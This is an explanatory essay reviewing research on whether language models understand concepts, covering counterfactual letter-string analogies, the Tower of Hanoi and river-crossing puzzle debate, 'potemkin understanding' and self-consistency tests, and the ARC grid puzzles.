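In the first line, only the last letter changes, from d to the next letter, e. The same change turns l into m, so the answer is i j k m. Most people give this answer, though i j k e is defensible, because "replace the last letter with e" also describes the first line.

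Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). GPT-3 did better overall without special training for the task, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

But the ordinary alphabet appears all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar sequences. Reordering the alphabet removes that help. Suppose that its first thirteen letters are

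x y l k w b f z t n j r q

that the other thirteen are

a h v g m u o p d i c s e

and that the puzzle is

b f z t → b f z n

p d i c → ?

Again only the last letter changes. In this alphabet n comes straight after t, and s comes straight after c, so the answer is p d i s. In a harder version, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. Here m is two places after v, and t is two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

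Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, found that GPT-3 did badly with a reordered alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people still did well. GPT-3 still did well on one type of puzzle, deleting a repeated letter, which can be solved without using an alphabet.

In a later, larger experiment, described in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and two more out of symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75.3%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models did worse when letters were moved and much worse with symbols.

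In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell says that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". By that definition, the models' decline is close to direct evidence against understanding, provided the new alphabets made the puzzles new without making them harder in some other way.

People's accuracy also falls when the puzzles get harder. In a fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) added complications such as doubled letters or a reversed order. With one complication, people's average fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%. With three, people averaged 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and the choice of alphabet hardly affected either score. The contrast between robust people and brittle models therefore holds mostly for the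 simplest puzzles.

### The counting excuse

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a reordered alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which requires exact counting. Language models count badly, so GPT-4 might fail at this step even if it could reason by analogy. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

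On the k w b f puzzle, GPT-4 wrote code that looked up each letter's position, counting from 0. The code turned q a h v into 12, 13, 14, 15 and q a h m into 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 identified the increase of two in the last number, wrote more code to move f two places along, and answered k w b t. The prompt had not told it to use code or consider positions.

In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that using code greatly improved GPT-4's performance, from 21.7% of the puzzles solved to about the same level as people. The version with code solved 22.5% when told not to run any, so the code itself made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before it answered helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people. GPT-4 could have memorised the puzzles, which were online before its training ended, but Webb and colleagues got nearly the same results with a new alphabet.

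With code, GPT-4 got 20 of 60 puzzles wrong when the step between letters was one place, and 30 of 60 when it was two. Its errors were concentrated in a few types of puzzle:

- It failed all 20 puzzles that asked it to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, and 14 of the 20 that asked it to sort letters.
- It failed 9 of 10 puzzles that asked it to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. In all nine it did not use code to measure the step, and assumed a step of one. In the tenth it measured the step and got the answer right.
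- On the other 70 puzzles it made only seven errors.

The extension puzzles support the excuse, because GPT-4 failed when it judged the distance unaided and succeeded when it measured it. The repair and sorting puzzles are more ambiguous. One sorting puzzle turns x k l y w into x y l k w, which puts the letters in order but also swaps the second and fourth. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues count 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors as following valid alternative rules like swapping. About 39% of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell examined in their first study also followed an alternative rule.

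Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the puzzles require counting. A solver can find the letter after c without knowing that c is the 24th letter. The solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in a new alphabet, which is what Lewis and Mitchell set out to test. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles.

Each side tested GPT-4 on its own version of the disputed step, and they got opposite results. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters from the reordered alphabet, at most two places apart, and asked for the distance between them. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell gave it one letter and asked for the next or previous one. For letters affected by the reordering, it got the next letter right almost every time and the previous letter right 97% of the time.

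These results are compatible, because finding a neighbour and measuring a distance are different tasks. Trouble with counting is therefore a good explanation for failures on puzzles with a step of two, which made up half of Webb and colleagues' set, but it explains little of the failure on Lewis and Mitchell's simple puzzles, which required only finding neighbouring letters. If a puzzle took five neighbour lookups and each succeeded 97% of the time, GPT-4 would get all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵), but it averaged only 45% on the simple puzzles.

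The 10.8% is also oddly low for a measure of counting, since random guessing among the five possible distances from −2 to 2 would give about 20%. Perhaps GPT-4 sometimes answered with the distance in the ordinary alphabet. If so, the familiar order interfered with the one in the prompt, and code helped by avoiding this interference as well as by counting. The interference would be an auxiliary factor, but it wouldn't answer Lewis and Mitchell's criticism, which is that GPT-4 is pulled towards familiar material.

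Code also turns a strange problem into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people also solve problems by recasting them in terms they know. GPT-4 did the recasting itself, which is evidence that it understood what kind of problem it faced. The result shows that GPT-4 with a code tool can solve these analogies at about a human level, but not that counting errors were the only reason it failed without the tool.

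People saw the reordered alphabet on a screen, much as GPT-4 received it in its prompt, and they too did worse when the step was two places instead of one. Measuring a distance therefore makes the task harder for people as well, but it hurt their performance much less than GPT-4's.

### Children, symbols and a moved blank

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle to adults, children aged 7 to 9 and newer models. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

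| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did about as well as the children or better on Greek letters, but all four did worse than the children on symbols. The children are the most useful comparison because they were no better than the models at the Latin puzzles. Greater general skill at analogies therefore cannot explain why the children transferred their skill to symbols and the models did not.

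Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models for the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did badly at this with symbols, so trouble with the list may explain some of its decline on the analogies. Claude 3.5 did well with all three lists, yet its analogies still got worse, so the same explanation doesn't fit. The analogy scores alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

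The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers limited each model's answer to ten tokens, which left no room to write out steps, while the children could think for as long as they liked. This limit may have hurt the models most when the list was unfamiliar.

Lewis and Mitchell also reported a result that counting cannot explain. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with one cell missing, and the solver works out the missing number from the pattern. GPT-4 solved 81.0% of these when the blank was in its usual place at the bottom right, compared with 71.5% for people. When the blank could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to its accuracy.

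Moving the blank does not change the pattern, so this is good evidence that GPT-4's method depended on the usual layout. When the blank is in the last cell, the model can simply continue the text, so GPT-4 might have grasped the pattern but been unable to apply it out of order. Even then, its understanding of the pattern would have been narrow, and people had no such trouble.

### Newer models and analogy

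The exchange did not cover reasoning models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still bases its account of letter strings on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. We can infer little from those figures about how the models of late 2026 would handle a reordered alphabet.

Results on other analogies are mixed. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on 100 matrix puzzles with the pictures written as numbers. The model solved 88% when the numbers came from a range of 10 and 86% when the range was 1,000. GPT-4 lacked this kind of steadiness, although this test changed the numbers and not their order. On *ARCANA* (2026), a broader test of analogy, GPT-5.2 answered about 19% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro about 13%, compared with 69% for people. Models that reason before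 answering can therefore still do much worse than people on some analogies, though not necessarily for the same reason as GPT-4.

Small models can have trouble even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models, given two worked examples, could solve most puzzles that replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Puzzles that replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet were harder. A Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. People also find the previous letter somewhat harder. The only puzzle in Stevenson and colleagues' set that used it was the hardest for both children and adults, who got it right 38% and 81% of the time, respectively.

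### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. The paper used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

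With two disks, the small one goes to the spare peg, the large one to the target and the small one on top of it, which makes three moves. *SmartPlay* (2023) gives the general method for n disks:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest disk.

Steps 1 and 3 are each a complete puzzle with one disk fewer, so the number of moves M is

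M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 moves. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, both kinds scored zero, which the researchers took as a sign that they have the same fundamental limitations.

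The reasoning models also wrote less when the puzzles became too hard for them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes this drop in tokens as a sign that the models implicitly recognised they could not finish and reduced their effort. A person might also give up, either because they didn't know the method or because they knew it and saw that the answer would run to 32,767 lines.

### Crossings that nobody can make

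*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the items had no solution. Its acknowledgements credit Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, but anyone can check the argument.

In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, up to five pairs can cross, but six or more cannot. Shojaee and colleagues included these impossible cases and scored the models' answers to them as failures.

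Every model fails an impossible item, whether or not it understands the puzzle, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the failure is no evidence either way. The item could have been informative if the scoring had counted "this cannot be done" as correct, since a model that had learned only what solutions look like would probably still have written something that looked like one.

This objection is correct and needs no experiment to support it. But it rules out only the items with six or more pairs, and it does not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved with any number of disks.

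### Long answers

A long answer can fail because the model runs out of room or because it makes a slip along the way. The *Comment* does the arithmetic for slips, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of errors that build up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability

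p^(2ⁿ − 1)

The table works this out for two values of p.

| Disks | Moves | Whole list right if p = 0.99 | Whole list right if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves would solve most five-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk ones, even though it is equally accurate at each move. A sudden collapse in scores therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning has suddenly failed. The taxi model likewise made few errors on short rides and many more on long ones.

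Occasional slips cannot explain why the models wrote less, though, because a model that knew the method and slipped should still produce a long list, with a mistake in it. The *Comment* suggests that the models have some awareness of their own length limits, so they may have cut the list short on purpose.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) separately tested whether models fail because their answers exceed the token limit. It used only the Tower of Hanoi, to avoid impossible items, and allowed 30,000 tokens for each answer. No answer reached that limit, and the paper concludes that a shortage of tokens was not the main constraint on the models' performance.

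This rules out only the simplest version of the excuse, that the limit cuts off a correct answer before it is finished. The version in the *Comment* is still possible, because a model that stops early never reaches the limit. Puzzles with short answers test that version better. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* derives solution lengths for the other puzzles. With ten checkers of each colour, the checkers puzzle takes (10 + 1)² − 1 = 120 moves, and the number of moves in the block-stacking puzzle grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. If models collapse on these puzzles at sizes where the answer is still short, neither slips nor a tendency to cut long answers short can be the main cause.

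River crossing shows why length is also a poor measure of difficulty, as the *Comment* points out. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips with a boat for three. But there are 175 ways to load the boat for the first trip, most of which immediately break the rules, and a solver has to search for a sequence that works. In the Tower of Hanoi, there are never more than three legal moves at any point. A model could fail at river crossing, the shorter puzzle, because it searches badly, and at the longer Tower of Hanoi because it cannot keep up a simple routine. The curves of accuracy against puzzle size would look much the same.

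### A program in place of a list

The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer to "distinguish reasoning from typing". The obvious one for the Tower of Hanoi is a short program. The three steps of the general method translate almost directly into code that prints the moves for any number of disks. Someone who can write this program from scratch has shown a better grasp of the puzzle than someone who lists the 31 moves for five disks, because the program covers every case.

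The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model's training data may include thousands of copies of it. GPT-4's code for the letter strings is stronger evidence, since the alphabet was invented and GPT-4 had to work out what the code should look for. A comparable test would change the Tower of Hanoi so that the textbook program no longer worked, for instance by scattering the disks over the pegs at the start or by banning moves between two of the pegs. A model that understood how the moves depend on one another should be able to adapt the program.

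A program also does not show whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a thousand steps without losing its place, which the original test measured. A model that cannot do this is less reliable, but being able to do it is not the same as understanding the procedure.

People would also find the written version of the task hard. At five seconds a move, ten disks would take 85 minutes and fifteen would take 45 hours. With real disks, a person can see the current position at every step and needs only the next move, but a model that writes out the whole list has to keep track of the position. Most teachers would accept an answer that gave the three steps and added "repeat as needed", but a program that checks lists of moves would give it zero.

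## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

Language models often state a rule correctly but fail to use it. A teacher who accepts the three-step method for the Tower of Hanoi in place of the full list of moves assumes that someone who can state the method can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failure from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It was then given an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out" and had to supply the missing last word of the third line. It chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

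A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may not know how its tokens are spelled. Ignorance doesn't explain "soft" as well, because GPT-4o seemed to know both the rhyme scheme and that the two words don't rhyme. The evidence here is that the same model performed inconsistently on the same material. But this inconsistency may not come from a failure to understand the concept. The second and fourth lines of the poem end in "frost" and "lost", which sound much like "soft", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong pair of lines. It may also have guessed when asked whether the words rhyme, and a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

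### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues use the example to question the exams that developers give models. Nobody can test a person on every possible haiku, but a few questions are usually enough, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

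They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to every piece of text that counts as valid and 0 to every piece that doesn't. Let g be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in H, and f(x) = g(x) for every x in S, then f = g

Suppose that everyone who misunderstands haiku either thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 or thinks that any three-line poem counts. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people who understand haiku will reject it. A model might reject that poem but accept one with a 6-7-5 pattern, a combination of answers that no person in the example would give. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a wrong answer a potemkin, after the legendary sham villages. They say that a model has potemkin understanding if it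 answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept.

An exam works because a person who misunderstands the concept is very unlikely to pass it. If models misunderstand concepts in different ways from people, nobody knows how likely a model without understanding is to pass, so a good score could be strong or weak evidence that the model understands. The argument therefore mainly concerns what passing shows about a model's understanding.

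Some evidence suggests that models organise concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 models anchor the meanings of abstract concepts. Even the strongest models' answers correlated with people's at only about 0.33, while people's answers correlated with one another's at about 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. But two speakers can associate "justice" with different things and still agree about which verdicts are just, so unusual associations don't necessarily lead to wrong answers.

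The formal definition has two weaknesses. It doesn't allow for slips, so a poet who knows exactly what a haiku is but once miscounts a syllable would have potemkin understanding. It also assumes that a model has only one interpretation of a concept, but GPT-4o treated "soft" as a rhyme for "out" when it filled the gap and as a non-rhyme when it judged the pair.

### How often models misapply what they define

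To measure the problem, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, wrote a definition of each, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, they judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
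- In generation, they wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as a theme or a required word.
- In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

The potemkin rate is how often a model got these questions wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. The overall rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The 0.55 doesn't mean that the models misclassified 55% of the examples. A model that guesses on a two-choice question is wrong half the time, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that guessing would score 1:

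published rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

GPT-4o's published rate for classification is 0.53, which is double its error rate of 26.5%. The error rate for all seven models together is 27.5%.

Doubling the error rate makes it look worse, though the doubled figure has a sensible meaning. If a model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses on the rest, it gets half of its guesses wrong, so twice its error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. On that assumption, GPT-4o guessed on 53% of the examples. But readers will take the figure for an ordinary error rate, particularly because the rates beside it, for generation and editing, were not doubled. For instance, GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 for generating game theory examples is seven failures out of nine, whereas a doubled rate would require an impossible three and a half.

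The conference version of the paper gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification. That must be an error, because the lowest rate for any single model is 0.47.

The next table gives plain error rates in percent, averaged over the seven models from the paper's results for each domain.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
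| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

In game theory, the models were much better at recognising examples than at writing them, but for biases the reverse was true. So there is no general rule that models explain concepts well and use them badly. The demands of each task seem to have mattered a great deal. For example, a good economics student without pencil and paper could fail one of the game theory tasks, which was to make a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse).

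For the biases, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists hired online. Another psychologist might well have disagreed with some of these answers, so part of the 35% probably reflects doubtful labels.

### People who recite what they cannot use

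A more basic objection is that people also define things they cannot apply. Many students who have memorised the definition of a Nash equilibrium for an exam could not find one in a table of payoffs. If so, a correct definition is not enough to show that a person understands a concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they had selected those examples to show this.

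Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of the objection, saying that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until the student had applied it a few times. So they simulated longer keystones, made of the definition plus up to four correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed would get ten further questions right. They report that the share succeeding rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, which they call a modest gain.

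Ten out of ten is a strict standard. A person who was right 95% of the time would reach it in only 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). The models probably had a good grasp of some concepts and a poor grasp of others. If their errors were spread evenly over all the concepts, an accuracy of 72.5% would produce ten correct answers in a row only about 4% of the time. The figure of 0.19 is well above that, although some of the difference arises because the simulation left out models that did no better than chance. The rise to 0.40 is further evidence, since four correct answers would not make the next ten any more likely to be correct if every concept were equally hard for every model.

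The objection doesn't affect the main practical finding. These models wrote correct definitions 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the generation tasks. A correct definition was therefore a poor guide to what they could do. The objection does undermine the claim that people don't show the same pattern, because for most of the results nobody knows how people would have done.

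A few examples don't depend on a comparison group. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. The task needs almost no calculation, so a competent system should rarely fail it. GPT-4o also gave the 5-7-5 rule for haiku and then failed to complete a first line that needed four more syllables. This example is weaker because a model that reads tokens may have as much trouble with syllables as with letters.

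### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could misapply a concept because it consistently applies a slightly wrong idea of it, or because it uses different ideas on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had each of nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judge in a separate query whether its own text was an example. This test uses no outside labels, so disputes about Reddit posts don't affect it.

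They doubled these scores too. Without the doubling, the models disagreed with themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with 52% of its own game theory examples and non-examples, about the same as a model that gave the same verdict on everything.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. An average of 11% is weak evidence for that. Suppose a system has one correct idea of a concept but makes mistakes in 10% of the examples it writes and, independently, in 5% of its judgments. It will disagree with itself whenever it makes exactly one of these mistakes, which happens 14% of the time (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05). GPT-4o's 32% is harder to explain by such mistakes.

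Self-contradiction also does not explain most of the misclassified examples. R1 disagreed with itself one sixteenth as often as GPT-4o did, but it misclassified nearly as many examples, 23.5% compared with 26.5%. Most of R1's errors must have another cause, such as a consistent misunderstanding, doubtful labels or examples that are hard to classify.

The paper's last test is a more general version of the same idea. A model answers a question from a standard exam, writes five related questions, answers those and then grades its answers. It also grades versions of them to which it has deliberately added a subtle error. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which the paper doubles to 0.62 and presents as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. The argument is that every mismatch means the model made a mistake in either answering or grading, and some mistakes go undetected.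 This is sound for the 31% but not for the doubled figure, which no longer measures how often a mistake was detected. A mistake also need not be a misunderstanding. A writer who finds an error when proofreading is also disagreeing with what they wrote earlier, and we usually take that as a sign of competence.

### Writing better than judging

Two years earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had proposed a different form of this mismatch, in which models can create what they do not understand. In people, the paper argues, understanding almost always comes before the ability to produce expert work. Models learn to reproduce expert work directly, so they might be able to produce it without understanding it.

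One experiment compared writing an answer with choosing the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing and worse at choosing. The gap grew when the wrong options were nearly right. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article every time when the other options were plainly off the subject, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right. People were accurate in both cases.

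The comparison favours writing, however, because any acceptable summary will do, while choosing requires rejecting wrong summaries designed to be tempting. People had the same advantage when writing, so their scores are the most useful part of the experiment.

Another experiment asked models about their own output. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. Models often made such errors. Here the researchers did not test people on texts they had written, but assumed that they would answer almost perfectly. That is plausible for simple questions, but it leaves the human half of the comparison untested. The experiments on pictures have the same weakness as the comparison between drawing hands and counting their fingers, because one system, Midjourney, made the images and others, such as CLIP and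 Bard, judged them.

GPT-4o's error with the rhyme was the opposite, since it wrote badly and judged well. Together, the two papers are better evidence that a model's writing and judging abilities can differ than that either ability is more advanced.

### What newer models do

The models in both papers are now old. Mancoridis and Hitzig's *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) extended the test of self-agreement to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and to 491 concepts from standard exams and professional tasks. It did not repeat the define-and-apply tasks, so the potemkin rates have no direct update.

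On average, the models rejected about 5% of their own examples and accepted about 17% of the texts they had written as non-examples. The mean of the two is 11%, the same as in 2025, but the models, concepts and prompts were different, so the match doesn't prove that nothing had improved. Some models did much better than average. GPT-5 rejected about 2% of its examples and accepted about 5% of its non-examples. GPT-4o, which had contradicted itself 32% of the time in 2025, was now almost perfectly consistent on several similar tests. Unless OpenAI had changed the model in between, the earlier result must have depended heavily on the choice of concepts or the wording of the prompts.

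The newer models had more trouble with other kinds of self-check. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve it. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, too close to 0 to distinguish from guessing. In another test, the models gave a right answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then had to say whether the reasoning was incomplete. They averaged −0.08. Either step could be at fault, since a model may try to leave a gap in its reasoning and fail.

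Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' self-agreement with how often they repeated medical mistakes from a collection confirmed by doctors. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. The association appears across the ten models but not within any one of them, and a model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent for the wrong reason. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating consistency as a sign of understanding, because a model can apply a wrong idea consistently.

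Newer models are also unreliable at judging definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. Most of the five models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught the false definitions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes with invented reasons. A model that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every false definition, so catching them is weak evidence of understanding. The researchers had expected models to recognise the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to miss the subtle changes. Claude Opus 4.6 did err in that direction, often noticing a problem but accepting the definition anyway.

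### Illusion, partial grasp or separate mechanisms

There are at least three ways to read these mismatches. The models' results count against the one suggested by the word "potemkin", that the understanding is an illusion and a correct definition is only a recitation. If that were true of the models in general, they should have done no better than chance when they applied the concepts. They classified 72.5% of the examples correctly and met the conditions in about 84% of the generation tasks on psychological biases, which required them to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to tell whether models use a concept better when they can define it than when they cannot.

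Another reading is that the understanding is partial, covering some concepts and cases but not others. The simulation with longer keystones supports this, and it fits the ordinary experience of learning a subject. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that predicting what a character in a story will do takes more than naming what the character believes, because the prediction also requires common sense and knowledge of causes. A model could therefore grasp the belief fully and still get the prediction wrong. But partial understanding doesn't explain the rhyme very well, since GPT-4o was right and wrong about the same two words.

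That kind of case is easier to explain if separate mechanisms serve each task. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), which uses "competence" to mean reliable execution, argues that models explain a procedure through one pathway and carry it out through another, with little coordination between them, and compares this to a split brain. Separate mechanisms could also explain why some models use a rule better than they answer questions about it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to grammatical sentences with their answers to direct questions about grammar, much as Hu and Frank did. In the languages with the most training data, the smallest Gemma 3 base model was 47 percentage points more accurate when judged by its probabilities than by its answers, while the gap for the largest was only 7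 points. People can also speak correctly without being able to explain the grammar, and nobody considers their grammar an illusion for that reason.

If poor coordination is the problem, a model that can check its work before answering should contradict itself less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. But R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, while V3 failed 36%. Poor coordination may therefore explain some of the self-contradiction, but it does not explain most of the errors in applying concepts.

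Behaviour alone cannot show how many mechanisms are involved, or whether a system of many parallel mechanisms can count as understanding anything. The work on letter counting suggests a more direct test. Researchers could check whether a model's internal activity, as it chooses "soft", already indicates that the word does not rhyme with "out". If it does, and strengthening that signal changes the choice, the model had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. If the signal appears only when somebody asks about the rhyme, that knowledge was not available to the process that wrote the line.

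## ARC's grid puzzles as a test of understanding

A model that defines a haiku correctly may only be repeating a definition from its training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to rule out this kind of repetition. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

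A puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to construct the output grid, including working out its size. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

One of the simplest puzzles uses three-by-three grids. Each row of the input has one grey cell, and in the output the whole row has a single colour. Suppose the examples show that a row turns red if its grey cell is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. If the grey cells in the new grid are, from top to bottom, on the right, on the left and in the middle, the answer is a green row, then a red row, then a yellow row. The solver has to work out from the examples alone that the grey cell's place within its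 row matters and that it makes no difference whether the row is at the top or the bottom.

The examples never fully determine the rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a program that generates extra examples for this puzzle and applies the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That rule also fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. So solving the puzzle as intended also requires a sense of which rules the designer would find natural.

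### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's starting point is that skill at a task does not measure intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Someone who plays chess well must have learned the game, which takes a general ability to learn. A chess program may have got its skill in some other way and be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. A simplified version of his formula is

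intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is harder the less a system's practice resembles the cases it later faces. The comparison assumes that every system reaches the same level of skill. If two students with the same background get the same mark, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a hundred, the one who needed ten hours is more intelligent by this definition.

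ARC's puzzles are meant to hold solvers' prior knowledge and experience constant. Every puzzle is new, so memory should not help, and each gives about three examples, so all solvers have the same small amount of experience with it. The puzzles require no language or general knowledge, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects hold together, that quantities can be compared and that one thing can be inside another. Chollet also wanted a test for which nobody could generate new practice material at will, so that developers could not get a good score by training on more of it.

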